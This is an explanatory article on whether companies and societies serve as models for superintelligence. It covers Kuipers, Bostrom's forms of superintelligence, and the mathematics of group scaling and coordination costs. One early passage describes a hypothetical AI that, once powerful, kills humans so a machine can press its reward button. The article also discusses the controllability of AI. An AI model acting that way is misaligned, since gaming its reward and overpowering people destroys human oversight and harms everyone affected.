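# Companies and Societies as Models for Superintelligence

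## Why companies and societies are compared with superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers disagree about how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be and whether anyone could control it. Because there is little direct evidence, many writers compare it with something that already exists and can do more than any one person. They most often choose companies, followed by states, the scientific community and humanity as a whole. Some writers call these groups superintelligences and use their history to predict how a superintelligent machine would behave.

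The strongest version of the claim is that a large company is a misaligned superintelligence made up of people. AI safety researchers call an AI "misaligned" if its goals differ from those of the people it affects. A company such as SpaceX designs rockets that no engineer could design alone, because the job needs specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics, and nobody masters all four. The company also works towards profit, growth or its own survival, which may overlap with humanity's goals but are not the same.

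### A short history of the comparison

The idea predates the present wave of AI. *Modeling Context, Collaboration, and Civilization in End-User Informatics* (2007) dismissed the superintelligence of science fiction as unnecessary because institutions had been developing real superintelligence for at least a century. It defined "managerial superintelligence" as any institutional capability to model and manage that substantially exceeds an individual's. The managers themselves did not have to be unusually clever. Later versions of the idea mostly agree, and attribute whatever is superhuman about a company to the way it combines its people.

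The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made a fuller argument in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He started from a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He argued that a corporation fits this definition. It has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. It stores some knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in the minds and skills of its staff. It draws inferences through business processes, and also when employees check a colleague's decision against the company's priorities before anyone acts. Kuipers extended the argument to unions, churches and governments.

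Kuipers cited Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence that a corporation is a separate agent from the people at the top. This could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. One could object that some managers simply defeated another manager. Kuipers accepted that description but replied that such politics is how a company decides, much as competing signals in the brain settle which neuron fires. The case does show that no one person fully controlled Apple. It is weaker evidence that Apple had a goal that none of the people inside it had, and philosophers still dispute what a group would need to have goals of its own.

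Kuipers claimed less than many later writers. He called corporations intelligent agents, but not superintelligent ones. He thought they lacked a conscience, because they cannot feel shame or guilt, and that they also lacked imagination, which he credited to individuals like Steve Jobs. He considered the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small. He feared that corporations would subjugate people rather than drive them extinct, and compared this to the situation of chickens and dairy cows, which do not face extinction.

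Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* compares corporations to an AI in a story about how AI might go wrong. People press a button whenever the AI answers a question correctly, and its goal is to collect button presses. It behaves well while it is weak. Once it has enough power, it finds that the surest way to get presses is to kill the humans and set up a machine to push the button. The essay suggests that profit has worked in the same way. For a long time, the pursuit of profit was closely but not perfectly aligned with human welfare, and firms earned money through new products and better living for their customers. Later they became strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. This adds a mechanism to Kuipers's account, since a goal can match human interests while an agent is weak and conflict with them once it is strong. The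 essay gives no evidence that such a turning point occurred, and it warns that any claim about the net benefits of profit-seeking is likely to fail under scrutiny, given the history of colonialism and racism.

Two science fiction writers brought the comparison to a wide audience in 2017. Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's capitalists, in imagining superintelligent AI, had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (Salon, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017). Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs", a view Boing Boing (2017) endorsed in its account of the speech. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), an essay on AI and education, borrows the comparison from Stross. Its title refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources making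 them.

### Three conclusions, three likenesses

Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, has observed that people who accept the comparison draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that companies are the real danger. Others think that companies have turned out well, so superintelligent AI will too. A more cautious group holds that people have learned to control companies and can apply the same lessons to AI. Each conclusion depends on a different similarity between companies and machines.

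The view that companies are the real danger rests on a similarity between their goals and those feared in a superintelligence. It requires that companies pursue goals that diverge from human welfare and have enough power to do damage, but not that they outthink people in every field. Chiang and Stross hold this view, and they add that technology billionaires who fear AI are projecting onto computers what they know about their own businesses. This claim about projection does not follow from the similarity in goals. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answered Chiang that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody infers from this that fusion power will never exist. Companies and machines with bad goals may both be dangerous.

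The hopeful conclusion needs a likeness in ability, and it also needs the machine to live under the same pressures that companies live under. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is a good specimen. The essay calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, and also a great force for good. It expects company boards to hand more and more decisions to computers until machines run the firms. The machines will need a lot of electricity, will have to earn money to pay for it, and will therefore go on serving customers within the rules of capitalism. Everything here depends on the machine needing customers. A company needs them because it is not powerful enough to take what it wants, and a system far more able than any company might not be in that position. The essay half concedes this: it says that machines will have a motive to cater to humans "at least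 for a while", and it expects much worse from superintelligent machines in the hands of governments, which make their own laws. (Katja Grace has used corporations in a more careful way, to argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe proves too much.)

We can learn how to control an AI system from companies only if the system shares the traits that make companies controllable. Miles names their slowness, which gives even governments time to respond. Kuipers's essay suggests that companies can also be controlled through their members, who can feel shame even though a corporation cannot. He hoped that companies could be made to draw on their members' sense of moral responsibility. An AI system that does the work without employees would lack this source of control.

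### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain that matters, and distinguished three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions.

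**Speed superintelligence** "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that rate amount to about four and a half years of thinking.

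**Collective superintelligence** is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. One example would be a network of millions of expert-level AI programs that cooperated far better than any present organisation. Existing groups are familiar but weaker versions of such a system. Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* repeats two of Bostrom's examples, building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise, in which different people can work on different components or in different restaurants. It also says that firms, countries and humankind can themselves fall under collective superintelligence, but the definition excludes any that exist today, because they are current cognitive systems and cannot far exceed their own performance.

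**Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, the book compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A mind that surpassed humans as humans surpass chimpanzees would be an example, and it might have ideas that no human could follow.

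AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, compares companies with all three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) and finds them closest to the collective form. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because such work breaks down into many human-sized pieces. Companies are not especially fast, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. On quality, the website suggests that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This thought experiment makes it plausible that numbers do not replace exceptional thought, but it does not prove it, because nobody can run the experiment and Einstein himself relied on geometry that others had worked out.

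Bostrom also claimed that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The forms would differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks they can do immediately, but share the same indirect reach. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, found this odd. He argued that processors have become enormously faster, but speed by itself never made AI better; the gains came from better theories and algorithms, along with greater capacity. This objection does not seem to answer Bostrom's claim, because a fast superintelligence would be doing research, which produces better theories and algorithms. If Bostrom is right, a human collective may also have a very long indirect reach, since companies are now trying to build superintelligent machines. There would still be a large difference between a company that has not yet built such a machine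 and the machine itself.

### One person or an organisation as the yardstick

Whether a company counts as superintelligent depends on what it is compared with. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses individual humans as the standard and still excludes companies. It requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community fail this test because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The claim that companies are not intellects is partly a matter of definition, and Kuipers would contest it. Their uneven performance is harder to dispute, because superintelligence requires superiority in almost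 every field and a company has it only in some.

Outperforming the best person is also a lower bar than outperforming an organisation. An AI could be somewhat better than the best human specialist in every field, and so be superintelligent compared with individuals, but a single such system could still take longer to design an airliner than a manufacturer with thousands of engineers. Writers who worry most about superintelligence usually mean something more capable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes systems that could supplant "not individuals but companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole".

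*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), a system must outperform large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The comparison group is the best that people could hypothetically assemble from the whole human population, and its result may come from an optimally sized team or from its single best member.

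Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. The system must reliably outperform them and finish faster, say by a factor of ten or more. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the system would have to outdo them within a year. The comparison is fixed to 2010 because humans become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising the standard. In the extreme case, a group could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the task, but experts confined to 2010 technology could not do that in ten years. On this scale, a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would lie somewhere between AGI and ASI.

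By this standard, no existing company is a superintelligence. The comparison group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field, and is assumed to be better coordinated than real ones are. The definition is weak in that nobody can assemble such a group, and it depends heavily on what "well-coordinated" means. A machine might outperform every actual organisation and still fall short of this ideal one. Genewein and colleagues present their terms as informal, and the definition works better as an indication of scale than as a test.

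### Ability, goals and controllability

The comparison raises separate questions about ability, goals and controllability. A company may resemble a superintelligent machine in one of these respects but not the others.

The question about ability is what a group can do that its members cannot. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured by the output of the group as a whole. This ability varies with the task. A parallel task splits into parts that people can do at the same time, such as selling coffee in thousands of shops. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before, so additional people mostly wait. There is a similar distinction in speed between throughput, which is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency, which is how long one piece of work takes. Large organisations tend to have high throughput and poor latency. *Superintelligence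 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, but that is one person's reaction. The organisation contributes procedures and incentives, which may have taken months or years to work out beforehand.

Larger groups also have disadvantages. Coordination cost is the time, information and effort lost in making members' work fit together, including losses from conflicting interests. Process loss is the gap between what the members could achieve together and what the group does achieve. Correlated errors are mistakes that members tend to make together, so adding members does not cancel them. Where such losses grow with the group, output may scale sublinearly, in proportion to *N* to a power below 1, where *N* is the number of members. If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many people produce ten times as much. A power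 above 1 means superlinear scaling, where output per head rises as the group grows. The same terms apply to a multi-agent system, in which several AI instances divide a task, exchange messages and combine their results, although the losses could be much larger or smaller.

The comparison of goals assumes that a company is a group agent, meaning a group that forms judgements and pursues goals as a unit, where these can't be reduced to the judgements and goals of any one member. If "the company's goal" is only shorthand for a compromise among managers, shareholders and staff, a company is a poor model for a machine that pursues a single objective. The claim that companies maximise profit is also only roughly true. Kuipers reviewed American court decisions and concluded that a for-profit corporation may lawfully consider employees, the community and the environment, as long as it can justify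 this by the long-term interest of its shareholders.

Controllability is the extent to which people outside a system can correct it, restrain it or shut it down, and it does not follow directly from ability or goals. A very able company with harmful goals may be easy to restrain if it moves slowly and its employees can refuse to cooperate. Influence over the people who write the rules may make even a less able company hard to restrain. Kuipers was uneasy about this because, although corporations exist only within human-made laws that humans can in principle change, they have become wealthy enough to influence those laws.

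## What a group gains from having more members

An extra member can help a group by doing part of the work, bringing a skill that the others lack, having a better idea, adding one more estimate to an average, or noticing a colleague's mistake. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, includes all of these among the ways groups might outperform individuals. Each benefit depends differently on the size of the group, which is easiest to see if we ignore the losses from coordination. Real groups lose a good deal through communication and poor incentives, but even without those losses, some of the benefits of adding a member shrink as the group grows.

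### More hands and more skills

In an example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. If the work consists of separate pieces and coordination takes no effort, throughput grows in proportion to the number of members until there are no pieces left to hand out. Adding members does not improve the quality of each piece, so each patient still gets the same hour of therapy.

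Most tasks also have some steps that have to be done in order. Robert Miles uses the example of adding up a thousand numbers. If each addition takes one second, one person needs about 1,000 seconds. Ten people need about 110 seconds, a hundred to add their own shares of the numbers and ten for one of them to add the subtotals. A hundred people also need about 110 seconds, ten for their own numbers and a hundred for the subtotals. Combining the subtotals in pairs would be faster, but each round can at best halve the number of figures left, so even an unlimited number of helpers would need ten rounds to add all thousand numbers. This delay comes from the structure of the sum and would remain even if everyone cooperated perfectly.

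Specialisation helps because people have limited time to learn. If each of the four fields in the SpaceX example took ten years to master, one engineer would need forty years to learn what four engineers could learn in ten. AI Impacts adds that teaching someone a method often takes less effort than leaving them to work it out, so members of a group can learn faster than they would alone. If coordination took no effort, the gain from specialisation would grow until the group had every skill the task needs. A fifth engineer on the rocket team would then add labour but no new skill. A large project may need a very large group to reach this point, since even making a pencil requires many separate trades.

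Miles points out that specialisation makes a group broader than any individual without making it better in any one field. A team's work on aerodynamics, for example, is as good as that of its best aerodynamicist. A larger group may contain a better aerodynamicist, and how much better depends on how quickly the quality of the best candidate rises with the number of candidates.

### The best of many ideas

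Thinking up a strategy is hard to divide among people, but everyone can propose one and the group can keep the best. Miles simulated this by drawing the quality of each person's idea independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two ideas in three score between 80 and 120. The simulated group always picked the best idea. According to the video's transcript, the average result was about 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and around 135 for a thousand.

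These figures are lower than the stated parameters imply. The expected best of *n* ideas is 100 + 20·*m*(*n*), where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *m*(*n*) is 0.56 for two draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so the team's best idea should average about 111, 150 and 165. Miles's figures would roughly fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12, which his program may have used.

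The corrected figures make large teams look better, but returns still diminish quickly. Going from one person to ten raises the expected best idea from 100 to 131. The next ninety people raise it to 150, and the next nine hundred to 165. For large *n*, *m*(*n*) grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n*. Miles left the case of seven billion people as an exercise, and the answer is about 228. That is 63 points above the team of a thousand, with seven million times as many people. The figure depends heavily on the bell curve, and nobody knows whether the quality of real ideas follows one so far from the average. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, as under a power law, the best of *n* grows as a power of *n*, and adding people helps much more.

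The assumption of independence also favours large teams, as Miles acknowledged. Colleagues often have the same training and know the same precedents. One way to model this is to split the quality of each idea into a part that the whole team shares and a part specific to each member, so that any two members' scores have a correlation of ρ. Choosing among the ideas cannot improve the shared part. The personal parts have a standard deviation of 20√(1−ρ), so the expected best becomes 100 + 20√(1−ρ)·*m*(*n*).

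| People | Independent ideas | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 114 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 129 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people do about as well as 55 independent ones. Correlation reduces every gain by the same factor, so as long as it is below 1, performance has no upper limit as the group grows.

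Miles also argued that such a team will never have an idea that no human could have. This must be true in his model, because each idea comes complete from one person. Members of real groups can also improve on each other's ideas, as Einstein did when he used existing geometry. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared groups that pick the best of several independent solutions with chains in which each person starts from the previous person's solution. The better method depended on the complexity of the problem and on an aspect of the individuals' skill. A chain may end with a solution that none of its members would have found alone, so Miles's model probably understates what groups can do over long periods. But each person in a chain has to wait for the one before, so adding people makes the chain slower.

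### Averages and votes

A group can estimate a quantity, such as the weight of an object or the cost of a bridge, by averaging its members' estimates. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*, so its typical error shrinks with the square root of *n*. Averaging a hundred estimates is therefore ten times as accurate as using one, but being a hundred times as accurate takes ten thousand estimates. AI Impacts cites a 1924 study by Gordon in which people estimated an object's weight. Group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones.

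Averaging is much less effective if people make the same mistakes. Let the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of *n* estimates then consists of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n*−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/*n*)

The second term shrinks toward zero as the group grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred estimates have a variance of 0.505σ², while two independent estimates have 0.5σ². No number of correlated estimates can be more accurate than 1/ρ independent ones, so even a correlation of 0.1 limits a crowd of any size to the accuracy of ten independent people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the problem more generally and also found that a set of dependent sources carries as much information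 as some smaller number of independent ones.

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

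Independence is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes can still have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and a set of concepts, and may sit in the same overheated room. If a witness lies convincingly, most of them will make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, and each juror is then right two times in three. In the other 20% it is misleading, and each juror is right one time in three. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of 101 is now almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right in about 80% of cases instead of 98%. Adding jurors would hardly raise that figure, so the jury needs better evidence to do better.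 In the encyclopedia's general version of the theorem, the reliability of a very large group approaches the probability that the evidence favors the correct answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither answer.

New members can also be worse than the old ones. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the three together are right only 79% of the time. It takes about forty of the less able voters to match the expert. A company could avoid this loss by letting the expert decide, or by giving the expert's vote more weight, if it knows who the expert is.

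### Catching mistakes

Members of a group can also stop each other's mistakes before the group acts on them. AI Impacts describes a 1932 study by Shaw that compared individuals with groups of four on reasoning problems and word puzzles. The groups did much better on the problems that anyone solved, mostly because they succeeded more often. Nobody solved the last two problems, but the records of the groups' attempts show that the suggestions they rejected were mostly wrong, and that someone other than the proposer had usually rejected them. This suggests that people see faults in other people's ideas more easily than in their own, although the evidence comes from failed attempts at two problems.

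If each checker independently spots a given mistake half the time, five checkers will together miss about 3% of mistakes and ten will miss about 0.1%. Each added checker catches fewer mistakes than the last, but only because fewer remain. However, if 10% of mistakes fall in a blind spot that every member shares, at least 10% will get through no matter how many people check.

People who check ideas for mistakes also reject some good ones. If each of twenty people can veto a proposal, and each independently vetoes 5% of the good ones by mistake, only about 36% of good proposals survive. A group can require more than one objection before it drops an idea, but then it lets more mistakes through. Perhaps for reasons like these, having more people to catch errors does not always help. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, which AI Impacts also reviews, groups beat individuals at guessing games like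 "twenty questions", but groups of four did no better than pairs.

### Diversity and ability

Correlation limits most of these gains, so a group could try to reduce it by choosing members who think differently, even if they are less able. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for this, using a computer simulation and a theorem, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

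In the simulation, each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. A problem solver is a rule made up of three step lengths, for example 1, 4 and 11. From its current point, this rule checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a group, each rule starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when every rule is stuck at the same point. With steps of up to 12, Hong and Page report that groups of the ten individually best rules reached an average of 92.56 over fifty trials, while groups of ten random rules reached 94.53. They attribute the difference to the best rules being similar and therefore getting stuck in the same places.

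The theorem is about a problem with a single best solution and a pool of solvers who never make a solution worse. No solver always finds the best solution, but someone in the pool can improve any other solution. One solver is better on average than any other. Hong and Page conclude that a large enough group drawn at random will then outperform an equally large group of the top performers from a still larger draw.

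The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a solver may then swap one for the other without making progress. Her main objection is that the theorem needs clones of each solver. Suppose the pool contains six solvers. Fifty random draws, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption can always find the best solution together. Making 10,000 draws and keeping the best fifty will instead produce fifty copies of the best solver. These copies do no better together than one does alone, so the random group wins. An employer choosing among job applicants is not in this situation, because applicants do not come in thousands of identical copies.

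Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but rejected the explanation. She put together groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that diversity, by that measure, helped the random groups.

Others have defended the result, especially the simulation, but later work has mostly narrowed it. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* argues that the result depends on the random landscape Hong and Page used, and that scores on such a landscape do not measure ability or expertise. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) removed the clones, added assumptions he considers more realistic, and derived a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem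 solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when.

The theorem therefore gives little guidance on how to build a team. The simulation does illustrate the value of solvers who get stuck in different places, and it also shows diminishing returns from adding more of them. In one run, the best single rule scored 87.3, the ten best rules together 93.2 and ten random rules 94.7, so most of the gain came from using a group instead of a single rule. Doubling the random group to twenty rules raised its average only from 94.53 to 94.72, even though the rules passed solutions to each other perfectly. For human groups, earlier research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* found that diversity tends to matter more when people estimate quantities, and ability more when they solve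 hard technical problems. This is expected from the calculations above, since lower correlation makes an average more accurate, while a hard technical problem needs at least one person who can solve it.

### Ideas that the group can recognise

A group gains from choosing among many ideas only if its decision-makers can tell which idea is best. Evaluating an idea is often easier than having it, but Miles warns that it can still be difficult or expensive. For example, anyone can see that a rocket design is bad after the rocket explodes, but seeing it in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that works. A company's ideas are therefore limited both by what its members can think of and by what its decision-makers can recognise as good.

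Miles's example of an idea beyond this limit is move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but Miles credits it with more or less winning the game. He argues that a company of human Go players would never have made it, because even if one of them had suggested it, the others would have rejected it.

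Move 37 shows that experts can misjudge an excellent move when they first see it, but it is less clear that a group could never have adopted it. People came to see the move as good after watching how the game went. A group of players with enough time could try strange moves in practice games and keep those that win, without understanding why they work. Companies do something similar when they test products on a small market. Such testing is slow, and it is impossible where a single failure would be ruinous. DeepMind, which is also a company, produced move 37 by building a program that it could judge by its results. Miles set such cases aside by assuming that companies do not use AI. The limit is real for a group that has to judge an idea before trying it, using human judgement alone, but that is a narrower claim than his.

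Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018) measured how much recognizing a correct solution matters in *The more the merrier?*. They gave online participants one of two kinds of puzzle. In the first, the participant had to find a closed route that visited every point in a network exactly once, which anyone can check by tracing the route. The second used a game called Geography, in which two players take turns extending a path through a network without repeating a point, and a player who cannot move loses. The participant had to find a move that guaranteed a win, and checking such a move requires thinking through the opponent's possible replies. Participants solved the hard versions of both puzzles at similar rates, 17 to 19%.

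The participants then judged a correct solution and a wrong one. Among those who had failed to solve the route puzzle, 88% accepted the correct solution and 94% rejected the wrong one. For Geography, the figures were 36% and 45%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

Amir and colleagues used these rates to simulate groups that decide by majority. If each member solves the puzzle with probability *P*, the chance that at least one of *N* members solves it is 1 − (1−*P*)^*N*, which is about nine in ten for twelve people. On the route puzzle, the group's success rate kept rising with its size and approached certainty. On Geography, it peaked at twelve members and then fell. Beyond that size, at least one member had almost always found the correct solution. Extra voters were more likely than not to misjudge it, so adding them made a correct majority less likely, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

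Amir and colleagues suggest having a separate group of experts choose among the solutions that a larger group proposes. That would help with Geography if the experts can recognise a winning move, so the group's success would depend on their skill. The groups were simulated from individual answers, and people who could discuss the puzzle might persuade each other of the right move. But the simulated members did not talk and had no conflicting interests, so problems with coordination cannot explain why the larger groups did worse.

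## Why coordination costs grow with the size of a group

People in real groups have to talk to each other, and they often want different things. Many writers expect this to hold back any organisation as it grows. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Members of a group must exchange information to make their work fit together.
2. The information they must exchange grows faster than the number of members.
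3. Members also have different interests, and the group loses effort to the conflict.
4. Therefore, output per member falls as the group grows.

These premises support the conclusion only if the costs outweigh what new members bring, such as skills the group lacked. Each premise holds for some kinds of work but not others.

### Messages between members

The best-known account of the communication problem is in Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. The project employed over a thousand people at its peak, and the system came out late and cost several times the estimate. Brooks blamed part of the trouble on the habit of measuring jobs in man-months, which implies that people and months are interchangeable. They are interchangeable in picking cotton, where workers don't need to talk to each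 other, but adding people doesn't speed up something that can't be divided, such as pregnancy. An operating system falls between these cases, since people can divide the work but then have to make the parts fit.

Brooks split the added burden into training and communication. Every newcomer must learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the work of training grows in proportion to the number of members. Communication grows faster if everyone's part has to fit with everyone else's, because each of *n* people must then coordinate with *n* − 1 colleagues, which makes *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

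A channel takes up time only when people use it. Suppose that coordinating with one colleague takes 1% of a person's working time. In a group of ten, everyone spends 9% of their time on coordination, and the group does the work of 9.1 people. In a group of fifty, everyone spends 49%, and the group does the work of 25.5 people. In a group of a hundred, everyone spends 99%, and the group does the work of one person. This assumes that everyone coordinates with all 99 others, and few managers would organise a hundred people that way.

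The managers of the OS/360 project decided that every programmer should see every project document. Within six months, each copy of the project workbook was about five feet thick, and programmers had to file an average of 150 changed pages a day.

Brooks also collected figures on how much interaction reduces programmers' output. Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems and found that programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year when they interacted very little, 5,000 with some interaction, and 1,500 with a lot. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, teams of 60 and 83 programmers produced roughly 600 words of program per person per year, while teams of 9 and 13 produced roughly 2,200.

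These figures fit the argument but do not isolate the effect of coordination. The larger Bell teams were writing more complex programs, and Brooks admitted he could not tell whether complexity had made the teams large or large teams had slowed the work. Longer programs take more effort per line even when one person writes them. In measurements Brooks cites, a program half as long took a single programmer less than a quarter of the time. A comparison of large projects with small ones will therefore overstate how much coordination slows the work unless it allows for the difficulty of the job.

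Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", is about a narrower problem. In his example, three people have four months to do a job, but the first quarter of it takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain and only two months are left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress that month. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people in the final month. They also have to divide the job up again and test it for longer. Brooks concluded that the project would finish just as late as if nobody had joined.

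Even in his own example, then, the project is no later than before, and Brooks introduced the law as an outrageous oversimplification. The law describes the period just after a group grows, when newcomers take up more of the group's time than they save. If the project had a year left, a month of training would probably save more time than it took. The entry *Brooks's Law* in a dictionary of programmers' slang explains the law more generally. The benefit of adding people grows in proportion to *N*, but the work of coordinating them grows in proportion to *N*². The entry also warns that this explanation is incomplete, and points to the "bazaar", the loosely organised style of open-source projects.

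### Work that has to wait

Computer engineers have a formula for how much serial work limits a group. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued against building machines with many processors, because part of any job would always resist division. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job, and a fraction α of it is serial. *N* workers can share only the rest, so they need α + (1−α)/*N*. Dividing one by this gives the speed-up, known as Amdahl's law:

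*N* / (1 + α(*N*−1))

Lawlor's *Performance Modeling* applies Amdahl's law to a program that is 80% parallel and runs on four processors. The serial part takes 20% of the original time and the parallel part another 20%, so the program runs 2.5 times as fast and spends half its time on the serial part. With more processors, the speed-up approaches one divided by the serial fraction, which is five here. If only 5% of a job is serial, the limit is twenty.

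This limit assumes a job of fixed size. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, contrasts it with John Gustafson's formula, in which the parallel part of the work grows with the number of processors. The speed-up is then α + (1−α)*N*. With α = 0.05, a hundred workers do about 95 times as much work as one, and the speed-up has no ceiling. Growing companies usually take on more work too, so their throughput can keep rising even if they cannot finish any single job more than twenty times as fast as one person. Gunther adds that computer engineers have found linear speed-up hard to achieve.

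Gunther's own formula, the universal scalability law, combines serial work with the cost of keeping everyone's information consistent. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, writes it as

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + α(*N*−1) + β*N*(*N*−1))

where *C*(*N*) is the output of *N* processors as a multiple of the output of one. The term with α covers waiting for something that others are using. The term with β covers the exchange of updates between pairs. In an online reservation system, for example, each sale changes what everyone else can sell, so all copies of the data have to agree. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If β is positive, output peaks at *N* = √((1−α)/β) and then falls.

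The table uses illustrative values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, which do not come from measurements of any team.

| Workers | Output with serial work only (β = 0) | Output with serial work and updating | Output per worker, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 | 0.001 |

With both costs, output peaks at 31 workers, who produce as much as nine would without these costs. A hundred workers produce less than ten do. If β, the cost of updating, were a tenth as large, output would peak at about 97 workers.

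Gunther compared the updating cost to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. Wide Awake Developers' *Coherence Penalty for Humans* (2018), a programmer's blog post, develops the analogy. Half a dozen people in one room may need only a weekly whiteboard session to agree on how things stand, while a large team across several time zones needs documents, walkthroughs and presentations. The post describes teams that felt as if they could lose half their people and move twice as fast. In the table's example, cutting the group from a hundred workers to fifty would raise output from 6.3 to 8.5. But the post's description is only an impression, and slow teams may have other problems.

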